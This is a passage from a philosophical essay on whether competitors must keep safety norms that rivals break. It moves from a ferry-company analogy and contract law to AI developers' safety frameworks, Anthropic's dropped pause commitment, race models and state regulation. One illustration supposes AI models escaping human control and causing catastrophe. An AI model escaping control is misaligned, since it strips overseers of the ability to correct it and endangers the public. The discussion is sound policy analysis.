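Hobbes is less helpful about the passengers. He distinguished injury, which a person can do only to someone he has a covenant with, from damage, which anyone can suffer. If a master orders his servant to give money to a stranger and the servant doesn't, the servant injures the master, but the stranger suffers the damage. Similarly, if one ferry company breaks its agreement with the other and passengers drown, that agreement gives the passengers no complaint. On the reliance argument they do have a complaint, because they boarded trusting the storm limit and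 the company encouraged them to.

### When the other side has not performed

Contract lawyers have worked out in more detail when one side's failure releases the other. In *Kingston v. Preston*, an English case from 1773, a silk merchant agreed to hand over his business to Kingston, who was to give good security for the price. Kingston did not give adequate security but sued for the business anyway. Lord Mansfield held that the merchant did not have to hand it over first, because the purpose of the security was to spare him from having to trust Kingston to pay.

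Under the Restatement of American contract law, one party may withhold its performance while the other's material failure to perform remains uncorrected. A trivial failure is not enough. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, decided in New York in 1921, the plans for a country house called for pipe made in Reading, Pennsylvania, but the builder mistakenly used some pipe of the same quality from other makers. The court held that the owner still had to pay the balance, less any difference in value, which was next to nothing. The brand was about as arbitrary as a wind limit of 40 knots. If one ferry company sails once in a 41-knot wind, the other can complain, but it can't treat the norm as no longer binding and sail in a hurricane.

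The Restatement also applies when a party only has reasonable grounds to expect a serious breach. That party can demand adequate assurance of performance and, where reasonable, suspend its own performance in the meantime. If no assurance comes within a reasonable time, it can treat the other party as having repudiated the contract. This seems an improvement on Hobbes, because a party that suspects a breach must ask for assurance before it can abandon the contract.

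People who follow a convention often haven't agreed to anything, but fairness supports a similar defence. Hart thought that those who restrain themselves are owed similar restraint. If he was right, a ferry company that sails in gales has little standing to object when its rival does the same.

This defence applies only to what the two sides owe each other. If a supplier fails to deliver lifejackets, a ferry company may refuse to pay for them, but it may not use that failure as an excuse to sail without them. Treaty law makes the same distinction. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a material breach may allow other states to suspend a treaty, for instance when one state's breach radically changes the position of all the others, as rearming might under a disarmament treaty. But there is an exception for humanitarian treaties that protect people, so a state can't mistreat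 its prisoners because its enemy has done so.

### What rivals may do to each other

Suppose a ferry company has charged £20 for ten years, and its rival borrows money for a new boat, assuming that the fare will stay the same. The first company then cuts its fare to £15, and the rival can't repay the loan. The rival relied on the first company's steady behaviour and suffered a serious loss, yet most people would say that the first company did nothing wrong. Anyone who argues that reliance creates obligations needs to explain why this loss doesn't count as grounds for one.

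*An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, by the philosopher Joseph Heath, describes competition as a prisoner's dilemma that society keeps going on purpose. Two sellers would both be better off if neither cut prices, but their customers gain when they do, and everyone else can use the resulting prices to judge how scarce things are. Similarly, if all runners train equally hard, the most talented still wins, and everyone has given up a great deal of time. In the film *Chariots of Fire*, British college athletes have an unspoken norm against training too much and resent an outsider who ignores it, but audiences side with the outsider.

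This shows that we can't judge from the earnings in the ferry table alone whether a norm deserves anyone's loyalty. A secret agreement to keep fares at £20 could have exactly the same payoffs as the storm limit, with 3 each for keeping it and 4 for the company that undercuts the other. But passengers, who aren't in the table, lose from the fare agreement and gain from the storm limit. A company that counted on its rival to keep fares high was relying on an arrangement against its own customers, so its reliance was not reasonable in the sense that premise 1 of the reliance argument requires.

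Heath thinks competitors may harm their rivals only by methods that serve the purpose of the competition. Cutting fares or improving the service does this, but profiting from what customers can't see does not. In Hungary in 1994, some paprika makers added ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead, to improve the colour of their spice. Other makers came under pressure to do the same, and officials eventually had to clear all the paprika from the shops. Skipping a hull inspection to pay for a lower fare also profits from what customers can't see.

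Arthur Applbaum, in *Ethics for Adversaries*, is more sceptical about such permissions. He concludes that institutions and their roles ordinarily can't make otherwise wrong acts permissible. To the argument that people who enter a competition consent to its rules, he replies that a person buying a used car may fully expect the dealer to lie about its defects without agreeing to be lied to. As Heath reads him, much adversarial conduct remains wrong pro tanto and is at best permissible all things considered, because of the good the institution does. Heath accepts the general point. Either way, the permission can't easily extend to passengers, who are not competing with anyone and whose safety is among the goods that competition is supposed to deliver.

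A company whose rival already cheats has a more sympathetic case. Heath observes that if one surgeon performs unnecessary operations, other surgeons have no particular reason to follow, whereas in a competition each cheat puts the honest at a disadvantage. He thinks this pressure may excuse a manager who gives in, but never justifies it, and that she ought to refuse to cheat even if she loses. He concedes that his rules are so demanding that competitive pressure would probably stop any corporation from keeping all of them in the near term. Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, adds that Heath's approach leaves managers much room to interpret their own duties, and argues that they should seek democratic guidance. Such guidance would help a ferry company that otherwise has to decide alone whether the storm limit protects passengers or only its larger rival.

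Heath's view also casts doubt on permanent retaliation. The threat that sustains the islanders' norm is to sail in storms, and passengers would suffer most if a company carried it out. Refusing to honour the rival's tickets or publishing its sailing record would be better, if that were enough to deter it.

### Doing one's share when others do not

A complying company may feel that it is bearing the burden of its rival's failings. Murphy, who doubted that the value of a practice could make its rules binding, has also defended a limit on what people owe when others do less than they should. He was writing about beneficence, the duty to promote other people's well-being, which he sees as a shared project. According to a review of his book *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), this "compliance condition" says that the demands on someone who complies should not exceed what they would be if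 everyone complied.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory* tests this idea on a case of Peter Singer's. Ten children are drowning in a pond, and each of the ten adults on the shore could save all of them. Nine adults walk away. If the last adult owes only her fair share, she may save one child and go home. Murphy says his principle may not apply to some special emergencies like this, though it would apply if they kept happening.

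The argument for the limit is that people should not have to suffer because of others' wrongdoing. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) replies that this is equally true of those who still need help, and that they would suffer far more. Kugelberg and Stemplowska also object that what each person owes depends on what others have already done. If one adult quickly saves all ten children at no cost to herself, the other nine adults have nothing left to do. It is then hard to see why their duties should shrink when others do more but never grow when others do less.

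Even if Murphy is right, his principle only limits what a ferry company owes when the other stops paying. Suppose the two companies equally share the £100,000 annual cost of a lifeboat, and one stops paying. On Murphy's principle, the other doesn't have to pay the whole £100,000, but it still owes its £50,000 if that would pay for a smaller boat that could save some of the people in danger.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska note that Murphy contrasts duties not to harm people with beneficence, because each person has these duties individually. A company's duty not to drown its own passengers isn't a share of any larger task, so a rival's failure can't reduce it. The rival's failure also adds less to the burden of this duty than it may seem to. On the islanders' crossing, keeping the storm limit leaves a company 1 worse off whether its rival keeps the limit (3 instead of 4) or not (0 instead of 1).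 The company is much poorer when its rival doesn't keep the limit, but most of that loss comes from the rival's conduct and would remain if the company started sailing in gales.

### Duties to rivals and duties to passengers

Drivers on an ordinary road have reason to trust one another, can see most breaches, lose very little by complying, and nearly always protect someone when they do. Competition can remove any of these conditions. How much of the duty remains depends on whom the company owes it to.

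| What is missing | Duty to the rival | Duty to passengers who rely on the norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assurance that the rival will comply | Suspended, except for a duty to seek assurance | Remains |
| A way to detect breaches | Fragile, because neither has much reason to trust the other | Remains, and matters more |
| An affordable cost | Usually outweighed | Outweighed only if the danger is slight |
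| Any protection from complying alone | Lapses | Lapses, if it really protects no one |

Hidden breaches have opposite effects in the two columns. A company that can't tell whether its rival inspects its hulls has less reason to trust that rival. But a passenger can't see the hull either, so she can't protect herself by choosing the other boat or staying at home. That makes premise 4 of the reliance argument, that nothing else would protect people adequately, more likely to be true. So a company's ability to skip an inspection without anyone knowing is a poor reason to think it is allowed to skip one.

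A company can sometimes end its duty to passengers by giving notice. If it announces in the spring that it will sail in winds of up to 50 knots, holidaymakers can go elsewhere. But islanders who need to reach the hospital may have no other way to travel, and most passengers won't know how much more dangerous 50 knots is than 40. An announcement would also alert the rival, so the company may want to delay it as long as it can. Keeping fares secret for that reason may be acceptable, but selling tickets to people who still believe in the old limit is close to deceiving them.

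A company has a stronger reason to match its competitors when refusing would ruin it than when refusing would only reduce its profits. Green, in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (1991), proposes five conditions under which other people's conduct can justify doing as they do, where Heath would allow only an excuse. One of them concerns harm that a person can't avoid if she refuses to join in. Green counts economic hardship as unavoidable when every way of escaping it would bring the greater hardship of going out of business. He also asks what a person's conduct would encourage if everyone knew about it. These conditions might justify a company in sailing at 41 knots if its only other choices were heavy losses or closure. They would hardly justify it in sailing at 60, because closing would not put lives at risk as sailing at that speed would. Heath's distinction seems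 too strict for the company sailing at 41 knots but right for the one sailing at 60.

The duty is weakest when keeping the norm no longer does any good. Suppose two fishing boats have agreed to leave a bay alone while the fish spawn, and one goes in and catches nearly everything. If the other stays out, it saves no fish. The philosopher Kurt Baier, whom Green quotes, thought that if the only reason to hold back is to avert some evil, and the evil can't be averted, "there is no reason why I should make a sacrifice". But a company in this position should first be sure that nothing can be averted. If staying out this year would help persuade the other boat to stay out next year, the sacrifice still has a point. Even when it has none, the company can support a law that would bind both boats. Heath's rules for business in his later book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* include one that firms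 should not oppose regulation meant to correct market failures.

Ferry companies might argue that their restraint protects nobody either, because passengers they turn away will board the rival's boat. If that boat is worse, they might even claim that sailing in the storm saves lives. Another of Green's conditions allows for such cases, where refusing to take part would unavoidably do more harm to the people at risk. He had in mind the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe, whose leaders often argued that cooperating would spare their communities something worse. Green accepts the logic of that argument but notes that its factual premise usually turned out to be tragically false. A ferry company has less excuse for the same mistake because it also earns money from the crossing. It would need good evidence that its passengers would otherwise have sailed that day on a more dangerous boat,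 and it should tell them before they board that the wind is over the limit.

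## Safety norms among competing AI developers

A few companies are competing to build the most capable AI models, and several of them warn that such models could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Many have published a safety framework describing the dangerous abilities their models might acquire and the precautions they will take in that case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

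Competing AI developers are in much the same position as the two ferry companies. Each may lose customers and staff to a rival that takes fewer precautions, and each cannot see most of its rivals' testing. Most of the people the precautions protect are not competitors themselves.

### The arbitrary parts of a safety framework

A developer has a duty not to cause mass deaths whether or not it has published a safety framework. That duty isn't arbitrary, but a framework turns it into numbers, dates and procedures, many of which could have been different.

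Anthropic (2023) described a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most advanced models, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic also sorted its precautions into numbered "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Another developer could have used different levels or none.

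The interval between tests is an even clearer example. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models for dangerous abilities at least every three months. In its public record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished testing three days late because its teams were improving the tests. It then lengthened the interval to six months so that teams would not have to rush. The delay probably endangered nobody, but without a deadline, outsiders could not have known that the tests were late, and the company might have kept postponing them.

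The interval between safety tests is arbitrary only within a range. If a dangerous ability doubles every six months, it grows by about 41 per cent between tests three months apart and by 100 per cent between tests six months apart. The same applies to a newer rule, reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. Ten or twenty days might work as well, but an hour would be too short.

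Some thresholds are hard to apply. Since February 2026 Anthropic has had a special category for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It revised the definition in April and again in July. It decided, for example, that a model would not count if it greatly sped up research but other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace the same. A developer can revise such a definition without betraying anyone, provided the new one still identifies the danger.

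### The pause commitment and its exceptions

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. "Scaling" meant making models more capable, whether with more computing power or with better methods. Anthropic said in a footnote that it might relax its precautions if society's defences improved, but that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

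Anthropic announced that its board had approved the policy and would have to approve any amendment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel that helps oversee the company. Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, but said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

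The second version, in October 2024, contained a much broader exception. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then make the case to the American government for regulation. Williams and Freund call this an "escape clause" and conclude that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. But the clause was in a footnote, and the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

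### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing protections against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. It now only recommends the much stronger security meant to stop even hostile governments from stealing a model, and it dropped its general commitment to pause.

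In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, including its reasons for thinking that the benefits of its models justify their risks. It also began to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals on which it grades itself, though it says they are not hard commitments. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors. In the appendix, a "highly capable" model is one that meets the two-years-in-one threshold.

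| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is about to have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall precautions, and delay as needed until it does |
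| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix contains no promise to delay if several developers are close together and at least one is careless, which may be the most likely case, or if Anthropic can't tell how careful the others are. Suppose four rivals have highly capable models, all are in fact careful, and Anthropic has an independent 80 per cent chance of obtaining strong evidence about each. Its chance of obtaining that evidence about all four is only about 41 per cent. Anthropic therefore requires much more assurance before it binds itself than a ferry company needed on the holidaymakers' crossing, where better-than-even odds were enough.

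Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's starting point has also changed. Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could weaken if its rivals fell short, but it now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two rules may lead to the same result when all developers know what the others are doing, but when none of them know, only the old rule favours caution.

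Anthropic has since amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company states that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations that the appendix doesn't cover. It first added similar language in April, as a clarification. Anthropic has thereby indicated its intentions, but it has not promised anyone that it will pause. Other amendments allow the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and require its approval of the reviewers. However, Anthropic now promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, as it had promised before. The number 200 is arbitrary, but it matters to an employee who had expected to see the evidence and now can't.

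### Would one company's restraint make anyone safer?

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

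Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, has defended it at greater length. He says such policies were supposed to push companies to improve their precautions and to give legislators something to build on, and he never expected a voluntary pause to be the main benefit. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons, because many departments had to work towards the same public goal. But he thinks its later requirements, such as protecting models against the best-resourced governments, were not achievable in the time available unless the company stopped for years or slowed down almost as much. He also thinks they gave staff an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because crossing it would have triggered such burdensome requirements.

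Karnofsky denies that the developers are in the kind of prisoner's dilemma the ferry companies face, where both would gain from an agreement. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity to overtake it. If he is right, a lone pause wouldn't persuade them to pause too. He accepts that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't think anyone can specify them well enough to commit now to pausing if they arise.

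A developer may argue that if it holds back, less careful competitors will take its place, much as a ferry company might say that passengers it turns away will board a worse boat. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of danger. If a terrorist can get the same help from any of three models, withdrawing one achieves little while the other two remain available. The argument is weaker for accidents. Suppose three developers each run a model with an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control and causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 2.97 per cent. If one developer holds back, the chance falls to 1.99 per cent, so its restraint removes almost all of the 1 per cent risk its own model would have posed.

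Anthropic could reply that it makes its rivals safer by staying in the race. But in this example, it would have to halve the risk from both rivals just to offset its own. That may be possible if they adopt its safety research, but it is a lot to assume. The carelessness of others is therefore a much better excuse for relaxing precautions against misuse than against losing control of one's own model.

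In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top". He admits that it works best when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into the race to develop AI as well as the race to the top, and that its own precautions are still far from adequate. Other critics add that a developer stops being cautious if it always keeps up with careless ones.

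Both sides are guessing about what rivals would do, and Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. But if it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because its rivals' models are dangerous too, it has agreed to compare its precautions with theirs in its Risk Report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Trust must both approve the report.

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks, to January. Scripps News reports that Amodei called the delays costly and said that the postponed training was a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. So a developer can announce a pause of a few weeks on its own without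 its share price falling, at least on the first day. A six-week postponement is poor evidence about a pause of a year or more, during which rivals might take Anthropic's customers and overtake its research.

### Who relied on the commitment to pause

Here, the reliance argument depends on whether Anthropic invited reasonable reliance on the pause, what people lost when it dropped the pause, and whether it gave them enough notice.

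Anthropic invited others to rely on its safety policy. It wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, that it was "unilaterally adopting" its policy, and it suggested that the pause was the policy's most notable part. At the time of Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, Anthropic described the policy as a formal directive of its board and said its preparations had sent employees a meaningful signal. It also recommended that companies let missed safety deadlines directly affect their ability to train and release models. One critic of the revision recalls more than a dozen conversations in which employees told him that the policy bound the company in advance. Karnofsky himself wishes the original had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

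It is less clear whether people were right to rely on the pause, because Anthropic had always said the policy would change. Anthropic could argue that it had kept its freedom to withdraw, like the companies that dealt with the Hong Kong government "subject to contract".

A power to amend a policy may cover only its details, or it may extend to giving up the whole undertaking. The details of this policy were partly arbitrary and the company was still learning which ones worked, so everyone should have expected it to revise them. A reader who learned that the interval between tests had gone from three months to six had no reason to feel misled. The pause, however, was the reason for having the tests. A company that called the pause a commitment and said it expected most updates to be incremental gave readers some reason to think it would not simply drop it.

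The escape clause of October 2024 weakens this reply for anyone who relied on the policy after that date, because a careful reader then knew that Anthropic might lower its safeguards because of a rival. But the clause applied only when a rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and it required Anthropic to acknowledge the danger. In February 2026 Anthropic changed the general rule instead of using the exception.

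The loss is the hardest condition to establish, and it varies greatly between the groups who might have relied on the pause.

| Group | What its members may have done | Their claim based on reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | Joined or stayed at Anthropic, or turned down other work | The strongest, especially for those who joined before October 2024 |
| Rivals | Adopted similar frameworks or spent more on precautions | Weak, unless they did so expecting Anthropic to pause |
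| Customers | Built their products on Claude | Weak so far, because existing protections remain |
| Governments | Used the frameworks as a model for laws, or left more to the companies | Uncertain, and they can still legislate |
| The public | Mostly nothing, because few people knew of the policy | Little or none |

Critics say that people chose careers because of the commitment. Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in this but is surprised by how few specific examples he has seen of who promised what and who made important plans because of it. Amodei indirectly supports the critics when he says that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, though he doesn't say that any of them mentioned the pause. An employee who turned down a charity job in 2023 because she trusted the pause has lost something she can't easily get back, but she has lost much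 less if she would have joined anyway for the salary or the research.

Governments are a more complicated case. Williams and Freund say that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This shows that legislators used the frameworks, but not that they would have written stricter laws if Anthropic had never promised to pause. A legislator who did hold back because of the promise could complain that she had lost two years, much as the Mahers could complain that they kept building because Waltons didn't tell them in time that it might not sign.

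The reliance argument is weakest for the people with the most at stake. Someone who has never heard of Anthropic hasn't made plans around its policy, but she could still die in a catastrophe that its model caused. Her complaint, like that of a pedestrian hit by the driver who had just come off the ferry, would rest on the duty not to put her life at risk. That duty existed before the policy, and the board can't amend it.

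Anthropic gave almost no public notice, publishing version 3.0 on the day it took effect, as its current rules for amendments allow. In its favour, it acted before the old commitment had required a pause, so nobody discovered the change in the middle of an emergency. Several critics gave it credit for announcing openly a change it would otherwise have made later. The households in the flood village that withdrew in March also did little wrong, because their neighbours had not yet bought spades. But some of Anthropic's employees had already been relying on the old policy for more than two years.

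Anthropic could have announced the change in February and kept the old rule until August. That would have given employees time to object or find other work, and governments time to respond. Karnofsky argues against waiting because he thought the old policy was distorting safety work every day. He says the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the most demanding thresholds within two years. Six months' notice might therefore have been manageable, though much harder if a model had crossed one in the spring.

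So the argument gives employees, and perhaps some officials, a claim to warning and explanation. Those who can show that they lost by relying on the pause may also have a claim to help. Anthropic gave a detailed explanation. The argument doesn't show that the company must now pause whenever the 2023 policy would have required it to. Anyone who thinks it must pause has to appeal to the promise itself, as Shiffrin would, or to the danger.

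The appeal to the promise depends on what Anthropic meant, which is disputed. Unlike France when it announced the end of its atmospheric tests, Anthropic may have intended to be bound only until its board decided otherwise. Critics reply that a company that can withdraw whenever it likes hasn't committed itself to anything and shouldn't have claimed to. If they are right, Anthropic may be at fault for what it said in 2023 as much as for what it did in 2026, because its statement may have breached Scanlon's principle of due care about the expectations one creates.

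### OpenAI's exception and the record of earlier pledges

Other developers have written exceptions for competition into their frameworks. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that this had happened. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

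This exception has the same structure as Anthropic's 2024 clause, with a strong default and a defined way out of it. Its last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom but only partly does so. Suppose we could score safeguards out of 100, and two careful companies are at 90 when a third releases a dangerous model at 40. Both careful companies could drop to 41 and still be more protective than the third. The condition about overall risk is therefore more important. In the earlier example, it would rarely allow a company to relax control over its own models, because an accident with one model adds to the danger from the others.

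Such clauses also depend on developers being able to find out what their rivals are doing. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House about testing, security and openness, and nine more joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen on these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On the commitment to protect the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 per cent, and most companies scored zero.

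The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so a firm with excellent but secret security would have scored badly. The figures are therefore weak evidence that companies broke their word, but much better evidence of how much assurance they gave one another, because rivals must judge mostly from the same public information.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several did so in time. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by then and published a full framework in August. A six-month delay is longer than Anthropic's three days, but the deadline was arbitrary in the same way. The delay matters only if anyone released a dangerous model in the meantime that they would have withheld under a finished framework.

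The companies at Seoul also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. Anthropic's version 3.0 fits poorly with this agreement because it contains no unconditional promise to stop. The company could still comply by stopping if that happened, or arguably by setting a very high threshold. Because each company chooses its own thresholds, the others have little to rely on.

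### Models of AI races

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put the fear of a race to the bottom into a simple model. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. The model assumes that:

- Each team has some ability, drawn at random from 0 to a maximum of *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
- The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down.
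- The winner's level of safety is the probability that no disaster follows.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

Suppose there are *n* teams and nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own. If all of them choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the higher chance of winning raises the team's expected payoff by *esx*/*μ*. But the cut also makes the team's own victory more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *x*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), and if this is more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

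With *μ* equal to 1 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and five teams each choose one fifth. If two teams each value a rival's safe victory half as much as their own (*e* = 0.5), both choose full safety. The danger therefore comes from how many teams compete and how much they mind losing, even though every team regards a disaster as the worst outcome.

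The model supports Anthropic's concern that competition erodes precautions, but it also counts against a careful company joining the race, because an extra team makes all the others less careful. It leaves out Amodei's hope that one team could teach the others easier ways of being safe. It also has only one race and one winner, so the threat of retaliation next season, which helped on the islanders' crossing, can't help here.

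*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, models AI development as a race over repeated rounds. In each round, developers choose between a safe but slow course and a fast one that might lead to a setback, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Han and colleagues assume that successful strategies spread among developers. When the prize can be won soon, those who ignore safety tend to win. Even so, the developers' interests conflict with society's only at some levels of risk. If the fast course is dangerous enough, developers avoid it for their own sake, and if it is nearly harmless, society does better when they take it. A rule requiring the same precautions at every level of risk could therefore do harm.

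Information about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, models a race in which each state trades safety for speed and a disaster harms them all. If the states learn that one of them is far ahead, they may compete less, but if they learn that they are nearly level, they may take greater risks to win. Races in this model are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

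None of these models has been fitted to data from AI companies, and nobody knows how large or final the prize is. If a lead of a few months would give one company lasting control of the technology, that company need not fear what its rivals do later, and the developers are in the situation Hobbes's fool had in mind. But if they will keep competing for customers for decades, each has much more to lose from a reputation for breaking its word.

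### Evaluators, the White House Accord and state laws

A developer that wants its rivals to trust it has to let someone check what it does. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and Amodei reports that the evaluators have started work. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match the commitment.

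In the ferry companies' game, evaluators would also benefit the rest of the industry. If they raised a rival's chance of discovering a breach from 10 to 75 per cent, retaliation would need only a 40 per cent chance of another season to work, down from about 83 per cent. But rivals learn about a breach only if the evaluators are free to report it outside the company. Private reports to the company's management may improve its safety, but they do not reassure its competitors. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, it would also be wise for evaluators to publish more about a company's precautions than about how close it is to the lead.

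On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It may still help by making a common scheme salient, as a legislature can by suggesting a solution to a coordination problem. Because the companies have all publicly accepted auditors, each can ask what the others' auditors have found. But a suggestion isn't enough where a company would gain by cheating no matter what the others did, and the accord leaves the companies to police themselves.

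California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The legislature left most of the framework's content to the companies, so the law works like one of Aquinas's determinations, except that the developer settles the details. A company could reasonably choose to run a test every five, six or seven months, but once it commits to six in its framework, the law requires it to keep to that schedule.

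The law thereby gives customers and rivals better grounds for relying on a framework, but it has two weaknesses. First, a developer can protect itself by promising little. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, as Williams and Freund note, so the more ambitious goals in its Responsible Scaling Policy need not become legal obligations. Second, a developer can change its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days, but not to warn anyone beforehand. People who relied on the old version would therefore have no more time to adjust than Anthropic's employees had in February 2026.

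Illinois's SB 315 addresses a different problem by requiring audits. A company's duty to follow its own safety framework does little to reassure rivals if only the company knows whether it is complying. Auditors can check compliance, but they can't strengthen a weak framework. To do that, a legislature would have to set minimum precautions that bind all competitors at once, which would also remove the excuse that a careful company would fall behind by acting alone.

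Anthropic's Dario Amodei now wants legislation to cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how quickly AI may be used to improve itself, and the overall pace of development. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by mid-January 2027. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that if the real problem was collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. A developer that says it can't restrain itself alone has a particularly strong reason to support rules that would restrain everyone.
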